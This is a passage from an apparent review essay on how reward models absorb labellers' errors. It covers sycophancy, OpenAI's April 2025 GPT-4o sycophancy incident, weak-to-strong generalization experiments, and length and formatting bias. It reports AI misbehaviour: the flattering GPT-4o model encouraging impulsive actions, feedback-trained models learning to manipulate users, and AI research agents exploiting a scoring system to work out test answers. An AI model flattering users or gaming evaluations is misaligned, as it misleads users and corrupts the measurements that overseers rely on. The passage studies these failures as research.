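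Changing who provides the labels would act earlier in the process. Labellers might prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than independent labelling.

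The available data fit the conjecture only loosely. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and they showed the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral and personal claims. But the largest overall gap was in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in questions, answers and instructions. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the questions and strangers label the same answers. Independent labellers wouldn't remove the problem in any case, since Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes preferred false answers even when judging responses to someone else's question.

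### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings played a part in the best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Over the following weekend, OpenAI noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about a day later.

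OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

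OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. It believes that the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on that feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

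A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections one point higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement two points higher than corrections. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.4 overall. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.2. For a policy that starts at 50% agreement with β = 0.2, this change in weight raises the agreement rate after training from 12% to 73%, even though neither signal has become better or worse at predicting its own labels.

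#### What the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

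Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this error because users who reward agreement when they rate responses will probably also prefer the more agreeable version in a trial. The experts were judging something closer to the intended target, but they had no measurement to weigh against the users' approval.

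Averages over all users can also hide harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Its results suggest that even if only a very small fraction of users reward harmful answers, reinforcement learning may teach a model to manipulate them. An A/B test that measures overall approval might barely detect this.

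#### How far the update fits the pattern

The outcome fairly clearly got worse after the update, which answers the second of the three questions for every case. The answers to the other two are less clear. OpenAI judged the outcome bad enough to withdraw the model, although it published no sycophancy rates from before and after.

OpenAI also published no accuracy figures for its reward models. Adding the thumbs signal very likely made the total reward a better predictor of users' approval, and the A/B test is consistent with that. But any such improvement came from adding a new kind of label and changing the balance between signals. OpenAI did not report building a more accurate model of the same labels. The hospital algorithm is limited as evidence in the same way.

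A reward signal built from users' ratings would include their liking for agreement, so a reward model that faithfully reproduced labelling errors probably contributed to the sycophancy. How much is unknown, because OpenAI made the other changes at the same time. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. This effect requires no change to the reward. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with each change alone. To isolate the role of accuracy, it would also need two reward models that were trained on thumbs ratings and differed only in how well they predicted them.

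## Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

Researchers seldom know which human labels are wrong, so they can't easily tell whether a larger reward model copies more of its labellers' errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model as the labeller. They already had the correct answers, so they could check how many of the small model's mistakes a larger model copied. This is the closest controlled test of whether extra capacity makes a model copy its labeller.

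The researchers, at OpenAI, used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Each experiment involved three models:

- **Supervisor:** a small model trained on correct labels for half of a dataset. It then labelled the other half.
- **Student:** a larger model trained only on the supervisor's labels.
- **Ceiling:** the same larger model trained on correct labels.

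They summarised each result as the "performance gap recovered":

recovery = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would score zero, and one that did as well as it would have with correct labels would score 100%. In an image-recognition version of the experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A much stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%, of the gap. A less capable student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it recovered more of its gap, 57.8%, even though it was less accurate.

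The main tasks were 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers, a set of chess puzzles, and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. For the comparisons, the "correct" label was the human labeller's choice. The reward modelling task therefore treats human judgement as the target, and the systematic labelling error is how the small model's labels differ from it.

### Reward models that learned the supervisor's mistakes

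Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the human choices rose and then fell, well before it had seen all of its training data once. The fall can't have come from memorising repeated examples, because there were none. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

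On the language datasets, the researchers tried stopping training when the student best predicted the supervisor's labels on unseen examples, and also when it best predicted the correct answers. Stopping by the correct answers gave about 10 points more recovery, so the version of a student with the highest label accuracy was often not the one with the highest target accuracy. Some of the difference may be luck, since the best of several noisy test scores tends to be an overestimate.

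This is good evidence that a model can get better at predicting its labeller's labels while getting worse at the task. But here the predictions improved because of longer training, not a larger model.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Comparing students of different sizes gave the opposite result, because larger students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. The researchers measured each student's label accuracy, which is how often it gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they shared some of the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, agreement showed a similar decline as students got larger.

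Some invented numbers show what this means for the two kinds of accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions:

| Student | Agrees when supervisor is right | Agrees when supervisor is wrong | Label accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 90% | 60% | 81% | 75% |
| Larger | 92% | 40% | 76% | 82% |

The larger student predicts its labeller's labels less accurately but performs the task better. This contradicts the premise that a stronger learner comes closer to predicting the labels as well as possible. If larger reward models behaved this way with human labellers, extra capacity would protect against labelling errors.

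The two findings are compatible because a large student can keep picking up errors during training and still finish with fewer than a small student. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors are hard for a pretrained model to fit with little fine-tuning data. With unlimited data, they expect a student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would reduce recovery to zero.

The student and supervisor may sometimes agree because they make the same mistakes independently. All the models had the same general architecture and pretraining data, so a student only slightly larger than its supervisor would probably get many of the same questions wrong whatever labels it learned from. A much larger student can answer many of them easily. The supervisor made these mistakes because it lacked ability, so a more able model is less prone to them. A more able model isn't necessarily less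 prone to share a human labeller's preference for answers that are polished or that agree with the labeller.

Burns and colleagues also warn that larger models might copy people's errors much more readily than they copied a small model's, in which case the experiment understates the risk of producing a human simulator. The student models probably learned little in pretraining about how a small language model goes wrong. But pretraining includes a vast amount of human writing, so language models may already predict human mistakes well.

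### Equal label accuracy, different errors

If ease of copying matters, two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes should produce different students when one set is easier to copy. An appendix reports tests of this, first with linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions. All the classifiers used features computed by the same language model. The supervisor had only some of these features, while the student had those and more, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did.

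| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own, which the student can reproduce exactly | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same overall error rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The errors of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | About as accurate as that supervisor before the flips |

In the mixed case, the student averaged out the random label flips but kept the supervisor's own systematic mistakes.

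Burns and colleagues then returned to fine-tuning on the language datasets. They took the correct labels and flipped as many as the supervisor had got wrong, using different rules to choose which ones. One rule flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and another flipped labels at random. Recovery varied widely between rules. Students learned the errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

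In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating the stated opinion. Average recovery was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.2 for the original questions. The students had learned to defer to the opinion even when they could have given a better answer.

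This closely resembles sycophancy, but these labels agreed with the stated opinion every time, whereas human labellers favour agreement only modestly.

So the argument that reward models learn the labeller is well supported for errors that are easy to spot. But prompt length and opinions stated in the prompt are too obvious to show what happens with subtle errors that only a larger model could learn.

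### Rewarding a student for trusting its own answers

Burns and colleagues also tried to make students copy less. Their most successful method on the language datasets, the auxiliary confidence loss, trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current answer:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor assigns a claim a 70% chance of being correct, but the student's prediction leans towards "incorrect", which counts as 0. Without the extra term, the target is 0.7 and training moves the student towards the supervisor's prediction. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, which reinforces the student's prediction.

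If the student rounds at 0.5, then once α reaches 0.5, the target for a question can't cross to the supervisor's answer, however confident the supervisor is. The supervisor can still change the student's answer through what the student learns from other questions, but its direct influence comes mostly at the start.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, they matched the correct answers more often than they matched their training labels, which means they avoided more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

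The method has several limits:

- It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it sometimes reduced accuracy when supervisor and student were close in size.
- It sometimes failed on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.
- It sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "correct". This requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.
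- When the supervisor's answer was in the prompt, average recovery was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 for the original questions.

The benefit of the confidence loss also depends on the student being right when it disagrees with the labels. If a reward model had learned the same misconception as its labellers during pretraining, the loss would strengthen that misconception.

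A different method worked best in reward modelling. Before training the student on preferences, the researchers trained it to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the point where the student was most accurate, recovery reached between 30% and 40%.

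One of their failed attempts was to add random noise to the supervisor's labels. This made students worse at imitating the supervisor, but ultimately no better at the task. Lowering label accuracy therefore doesn't help by itself, because noise obscures the good part of a labeller's judgement as well as the bad.

#### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Newer methods recover far more of the gap on preference data, so the low recovery in the original reward modelling task is not a fixed limit. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a recovery of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

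One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, models the supervisor's mistakes explicitly. It compares the student's prediction before any training with the supervisor's label, and estimates how likely the label is to be wrong given how confident and consistent each model is. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate. This is a practical version of the separate model of mistakes that Christiano considered essential. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires an extra assumption, which here is that the student's initial predictions are informative.

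That assumption can fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the method on preference data for a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial predictions on those comparisons were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect they had not elicited them well enough.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct labels guided their choice of methods. Developers who have no correct answers for their task can't select methods this way. In some cases the agents used the scoring system to work out individual test answers. The best method still carried over to mathematics and programming datasets that the agents had not used to develop it.

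### Why failing to fit the labels can help

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved an inequality that relates a student's improvement to how badly it fits its labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error and the supervisor's error are average squared differences from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

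The proof treats each possible way of making predictions as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. Training picks the point nearest to the supervisor among those the student can reach. If the truth is also within reach, and the reachable points form a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members), then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality.

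The result therefore rests on four assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error.
- The student's possible predictions form a convex set, as they do when training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The student finds the best possible fit, as if it had unlimited labels.
- The student is able to represent the truth exactly.

A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, which shrink as the student gets closer to being able to represent the truth and as the number of labels grows. Neither theorem covers classification, so they don't apply directly to a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula.

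Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks such as estimating a molecule's solubility, and the student's improvement was close to its misfit. But in a simulation with very little pretraining data, an eight-layer network had learned worse features than a two-layer one and did worse than its supervisor, so a larger model isn't always stronger.

#### What the inequality implies about capacity

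For linear students, the inequality becomes an equality. Suppose two linear students can both represent the target, and the larger can represent everything the smaller can. The larger student's misfit to the labels is then the same or lower, so its error on the target is the same or higher. This is a clear case of the concern about better reward models, because each unit decrease in misfit raises the error by exactly one unit.

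A small student usually can't represent the truth, though. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula that covers this case as well, for students that amount to a projection onto a linear space:

student's error = error with perfect labels + inherited error

The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. A larger student makes fewer errors of its own but inherits more of the supervisor's. It does worse overall only if the inherited error rises by more than the student's own error falls. The Gaussian model has the same kind of trade-off.

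Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors in two situations both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if, for example, the student's error with perfect labels is 2 and the supervisor's error has one component of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that can represent only the small component then has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can represent only the large component has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

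They also show that a developer can't tell from unlabelled data which situation they are in. They construct two possible worlds with identical inputs, supervisors and students. Learning from the same supervisor reduces error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Telling the worlds apart requires some correct labels. When the developer is choosing among supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on how many comparisons between supervisors remain unsettled, and doesn't grow with the size of the student.

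These formulas explain how greater capacity could help or hurt, and Burns and colleagues observed both outcomes in their experiments. The linear classifiers could represent all the supervisor's errors and gained little. The large language models apparently didn't fit many of those errors, at least with the data they had.

### Biased supervisors and unfamiliar data

A small model's ordinary mistakes are a fairly mild test, because human labellers often share a bias tied to some visible feature. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors with this kind of bias. For example, a supervisor that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal partly by its background.

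In their theory, a student with enough labels always improves on such a supervisor if unusual pairings, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labels for the student. If the proportions differ, the student may not improve on the supervisor, however many labels it has. Experiments on several image datasets supported this. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved its results when the proportions differed a lot.

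The theory assumes that a stronger model represents background more simply and separates it better from the animal. This is plausible for cows and camels, but would be more doubtful for a reward model that has to separate a persuasive answer from a correct one.

How much a student gains also depends on what it knows that its supervisor doesn't, because a student that tends to make the same mistakes as its supervisor is less able to correct them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It also tests whether the similarity of supervisor and student predicts the gain across 12 pairs of models. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that gains depend on complementary knowledge and not only on the supervisor's accuracy.

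Gains can also shrink on new kinds of data. For *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion. They tested these students on preference datasets that neither the students nor their supervisors had learned from. One student was 1.48 points more accurate than its supervisor on data like its training set, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another dataset about harmlessness.

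Another student, trained with the confidence loss, had a recovery of 1,537.5% on familiar data but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different dataset. The percentage is so large because the student's improvement is divided by a very small gap between supervisor and ceiling. If that gap is 0.1 points, an improvement of 1.5 points counts as 1,500%.

Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal features towards the peculiarities of one dataset. Penalising large changes to those features usually helped, though not for every pair of datasets. Poor transfer between datasets matters here because optimisation also changes the kind of answers a reward model has to score.

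### The missing step from reward model to policy

Burns and colleagues treated accuracy as the goal. They measured their reward models' label accuracy and target accuracy but did not train a policy on any of the models, and they left for future work whether the models would withstand optimisation. A reward model can copy fewer of its labeller's mistakes on average and still give very high scores to a few bad answers that a policy would find, so these results don't show how the reward models would affect a policy's outputs.

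Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) included that step in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. In one of their pipelines, a weak policy labels pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those labels, and a strong policy trains on the reward model's scores. They counted how many of the strong policy's errors were "blind-spot" errors, where it confidently preferred the wrong answer and the weak policy was unsure. These errors were most closely associated with how widely the strong policy's confidence varied. The strong policy was not simply copying the weak policy's judgement when it made these errors, because it would then have been unsure too.

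The researchers gave each policy pairs of existing answers and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the one humans chose. This tests how the policy ranks existing answers, but not the quality of the answers it generates.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes fine-tuning reward models on biased preference data, training policies on the answers those models select, and examining whether the bias carries over. A similar experiment with reward models of several sizes would directly test the effect of capacity.

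Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies a reward model's capacity under systematic labelling error and measures the true outcome after optimisation. Two studies come close. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains policies using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compares reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. But in both, the gold reward model that defines a good outcome also provides the labels, so they contain no systematic error for a larger model to learn.

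## Length and style: a bias that larger reward models can lose

Favouring length and formatting is a labelling error that researchers can easily measure without an answer key, because a program can count an answer's words, bullet points and bold phrases. They can measure the same bias in a reward model. Labellers clearly favour both length and formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and 39% of winners contained a list, compared with 32% of losers.

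Length is partly a sign of quality, since a long reply on a technical forum often means its writer put more effort into it. But padding a finished answer doesn't improve it, and it is usually far easier for a policy to write a longer answer than a better one.

In the Gaussian model, the share of the labelling error that a reward model had learned, c, ran from 0 to 1. For length, c can exceed 1, because a reward model can favour long answers more than its labellers do. If c = 2 and Var(e) = 0.5, the score's correlation with the labels is 0.90, but best-of-100 gains only 1.07 on the target, compared with 1.77 for a perfect model of the same labellers. So predicting the labels more accurately helps a reward model that exaggerates its labellers' bias, but may harm one that has learned only part of it.

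### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on three datasets, then grouped the policies' answers so that lengths within each group differed by no more than 20 tokens. If training had improved the answers in other ways, the reward should also have risen within each group.

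They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, compared both kinds of policy with the starting model:

| Training data | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices) | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
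| Stack (forum votes) | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (machine-made preferences) | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges may prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the longest answer won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons, even though these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length alone. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

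The labels favoured length much less than the reward model did. Labellers preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. In most of its confident mistakes, the model scored the longer answer higher when the labeller had chosen the shorter one. A reward model that only copied its labellers would make that mistake less often.

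The researchers added training pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer taken from a different question. This made the reward models more accurate and less dependent on length. On WebGPT, label accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5% and the correlation with length fell to 0.35. On the forum data, accuracy rose from 70% to 72.6% and the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The effect on policies was mixed. Judges preferred the new policy to the standard one in 58% of forum comparisons, 49% of WebGPT comparisons and 44% of comparisons on the third dataset.

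### Teaching a reward model to like lists

A reward model can also pick up a taste for formatting from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues started with a preference dataset from which they had removed every example containing a list. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that one was formatted as a list, always labelling the list as better. To test the result, they used 200 similar pairs, on which an unbiased reward model should choose the list about half the time:

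| Share of added list examples | List chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was about 100 pairs or fewer. Bold text needed more examples, but at 0.70% the reward model chose the bold version 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

These reward models learned an error from their labels, much as Burns and colleagues' student models quickly learned errors on the longest prompts. But the conditions were close to ideal for learning it. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format, and no other example contradicted the preference for lists. The experiment shows how easily a reward model learns a visible bias, but it used only one size of model, with 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would resist the bias.

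### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, did vary the size of the reward model in *WorldPM*. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, they labelled the reply with more net votes as the preferred one, counting the questioner's acceptance as an extra vote. They used each pair only once in training.

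They tracked the usual training penalty, or loss, on 12 sets of test pairs from other sources:

| Type of test | What makes an answer better | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (3 sets) | The other answer is wrong, off-topic or incomplete by design | Loss fell steadily with more data, at every size |
| Known answers (6 sets) | Correct code, mathematics or facts, or following instructions | The 1.5B model improved on none and the 72B model on all six; the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones |
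| Preferences (3 sets) | The choice of Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss levelled off or rose with more data, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well |

The first two groups roughly measure target accuracy, and the third measures agreement with labellers. Scale therefore improved the reward models' accuracy on the target while their agreement with these labellers stalled, the reverse of the feared pattern.

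#### Less style than before, but still more than the labels

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the stall to style. On held-out forum pairs, they measured how often the reward model and the voters each chose the longer reply. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In a balanced set of pairs it equals 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of pairs in which the longer reply is chosen, so it is 0 at 50% and 0.2 at 60%.

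More data and larger models raised accuracy on the forum labels and reduced how strongly the model's choices correlated with length and amount of formatting. But both correlations stayed higher than in the voters' own choices, so even the 72B model exaggerated the voters' preference for length and formatting.

Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer reply had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The first figure then hardly moved, while the second kept rising. Suppose that the longer reply wins 60% of the time, as it did in Singhal and colleagues' forum data, and that accuracy on the other pairs eventually reaches 70%:

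| Stage | Right when longer reply won | Right when shorter reply won | Label accuracy | Chooses longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 82% | 57% | 72% | 66% |
| Later | 82% | 70% | 77% | 61% |
| Perfect fit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

"Longer is better" is an easy rule that gets most pairs right, so the model learns it first. To reduce its loss further, it has to learn what makes the shorter reply sometimes win. It then stops exaggerating the voters' preference for length, but even a perfect fit would reproduce the preference itself. The *WorldPM* models never reached the point where only this copied bias remains, so the experiment can't show what happens then.

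### Taking style out of the comparison

If test labels favor style, a reward model that gives style less weight scores lower. Style control can correct for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added controls for emojis and emotional tone.

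Wang and colleagues adapted the method to reward models. They predicted each test label from two things together:

R = α × (difference in reward scores) + β × (differences in style)

The style features are length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. For each feature, the difference between the two answers is divided by their total, so the length difference between a 200-token answer and a 100-token one is (200 − 100) / 300, or 0.33. α and β are the weights that best fit the test labels.

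For example, suppose the reward model scores the longer of these two answers 0.5 points lower, but the labeller chose it. Without style control and with α = 1, the model gives that choice a 38% chance and receives a penalty of 0.97. If the fitted β for length is 3, style adds one point in the longer answer's favour. The predicted chance rises to 62% and the penalty drops to 0.47, because the reward model is no longer penalised for the labeller's preference for length.

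With style control, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the Chatbot Arena and trained-annotator labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. Style control also made more difference as models grew, except on the trained annotators' labels, where it made little difference at any size. This fits the explanation that scale made the models more neutral about style.

But style can't explain everything, because more training data brought no improvement on the preference sets even after the correction. Wang and colleagues don't settle the cause, but they suspect that forum voters and the test labellers differ in other ways too. Style control also can't separate padding from useful detail. If labellers chose a longer answer because it explained more, the correction removes that preference as well.

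#### Different labellers

The training labels came from forum voters, and the test labels came from other people and GPT-4. Accuracy on the forum votes rose with scale, and only agreement with the other labellers stalled. The result shows that predicting one group's judgements more closely can improve accuracy on the target, at least when those judgements are fairly good. StackExchange is strictly moderated, and reward models trained on its votes did better on every benchmark than those trained on votes from Reddit or Quora. The result doesn't show a reward model improving on the target while getting worse at predicting its own labellers.

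Some of the disagreements were clearly mistakes by the test labellers. One question asked whether, for all integers, a + c divides b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. A Chatbot Arena voter chose an answer that claimed to prove it. The other answer gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The reward model scored the counterexample 2.6 points higher, or 93% confidence. It was correct, but received a penalty of 2.67 for disagreeing with the voter. The researchers picked such cases as illustrations, so we can infer little from them about how common these mistakes are.

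After forum training, the reward models could spot planted factual errors in chat answers about 90% of the time. When the researchers later trained the 72B model on three ordinary preference datasets, its accuracy on that test fell to between 79% and 85%, even with style control. Fitting a new group's labels had reduced target accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the disruption of simple features. They changed the labels in this step and kept the model's size the same.

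#### What happened to policies

The reward models' neutrality carried over to the answers they selected. When they chose the best of 256 answers from a 7B language model, the chosen answers got shorter as training went on, and the 72B reward model chose shorter answers than the 7B reward model did. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B reward model's choices were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, where the AI judge gets no such instruction, scores mostly followed length until the researchers corrected for it.

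They also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning against each of two 72B reward models. Both reward models had learned from the same in-house preferences, but only one had first trained on the forum votes. The policy trained against that one scored higher on all eight benchmarks, including coding (64.5 versus 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 versus 73.5). Burns and colleagues did not include this kind of policy comparison. However, AI judges scored many of the benchmarks, and the comparison varies the amount of training data instead of the reward model's capacity.

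### Copied and exaggerated bias

The forum experiment compares a reward model with its labellers on natural answers, in which length, formatting and content vary together. The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, described earlier, separated them and found that reward models often disagreed with people, especially about vagueness and jargon. The figures for length and jargon show the direction of the error:

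| Rewritten answer | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The training labels help explain the second row. When only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical terms often came with expert content. The rewritten answers had the terms without any extra expertise, and people's judgments reflected this difference much more often than the reward models' scores did. Here the reward model scores a sign of quality as if it were quality itself. This is estimation error, which a model that predicted people's judgments better would make less often.

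The reward models' bias toward lists looks more like a copy of human preference. Labellers chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer had a list, and people in the experiment liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Improving label accuracy would not change that preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues removed some of the exaggeration by training the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with added length, jargon or vagueness was marked as the worse one. The models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time and the one with more jargon about 23% of the time, both closer to the human figures. Their average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

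This evidence has limits. The results are averages over four reward models, so they can't show whether the larger ones exaggerated less. Three of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements on vagueness. For the other features, the judges had to justify each choice in writing, and hurried labellers might be more easily impressed.

### What correcting for length costs

If labellers really favour length, removing all trace of it from a reward model should make the model worse at predicting them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found exactly this with a 7B reward model trained on WebGPT's human choices. They tried two standard corrections and one of their own:

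| Reward model | Label accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Wrong when labeller chose longer answer | Wrong when labeller chose shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Training data balanced by length | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| Separate length score, then discarded | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Length weighted according to the question | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

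The error rates imply that the uncorrected model chose the longer answer in nearly three quarters of pairs, whereas Singhal and colleagues found that WebGPT's labellers did so in 56%. Because the model favoured longer answers more than the labellers did, a correction could have made it both less biased and more accurate. The two standard corrections went too far and removed the labellers' real preference for longer answers as well as the model's excess.

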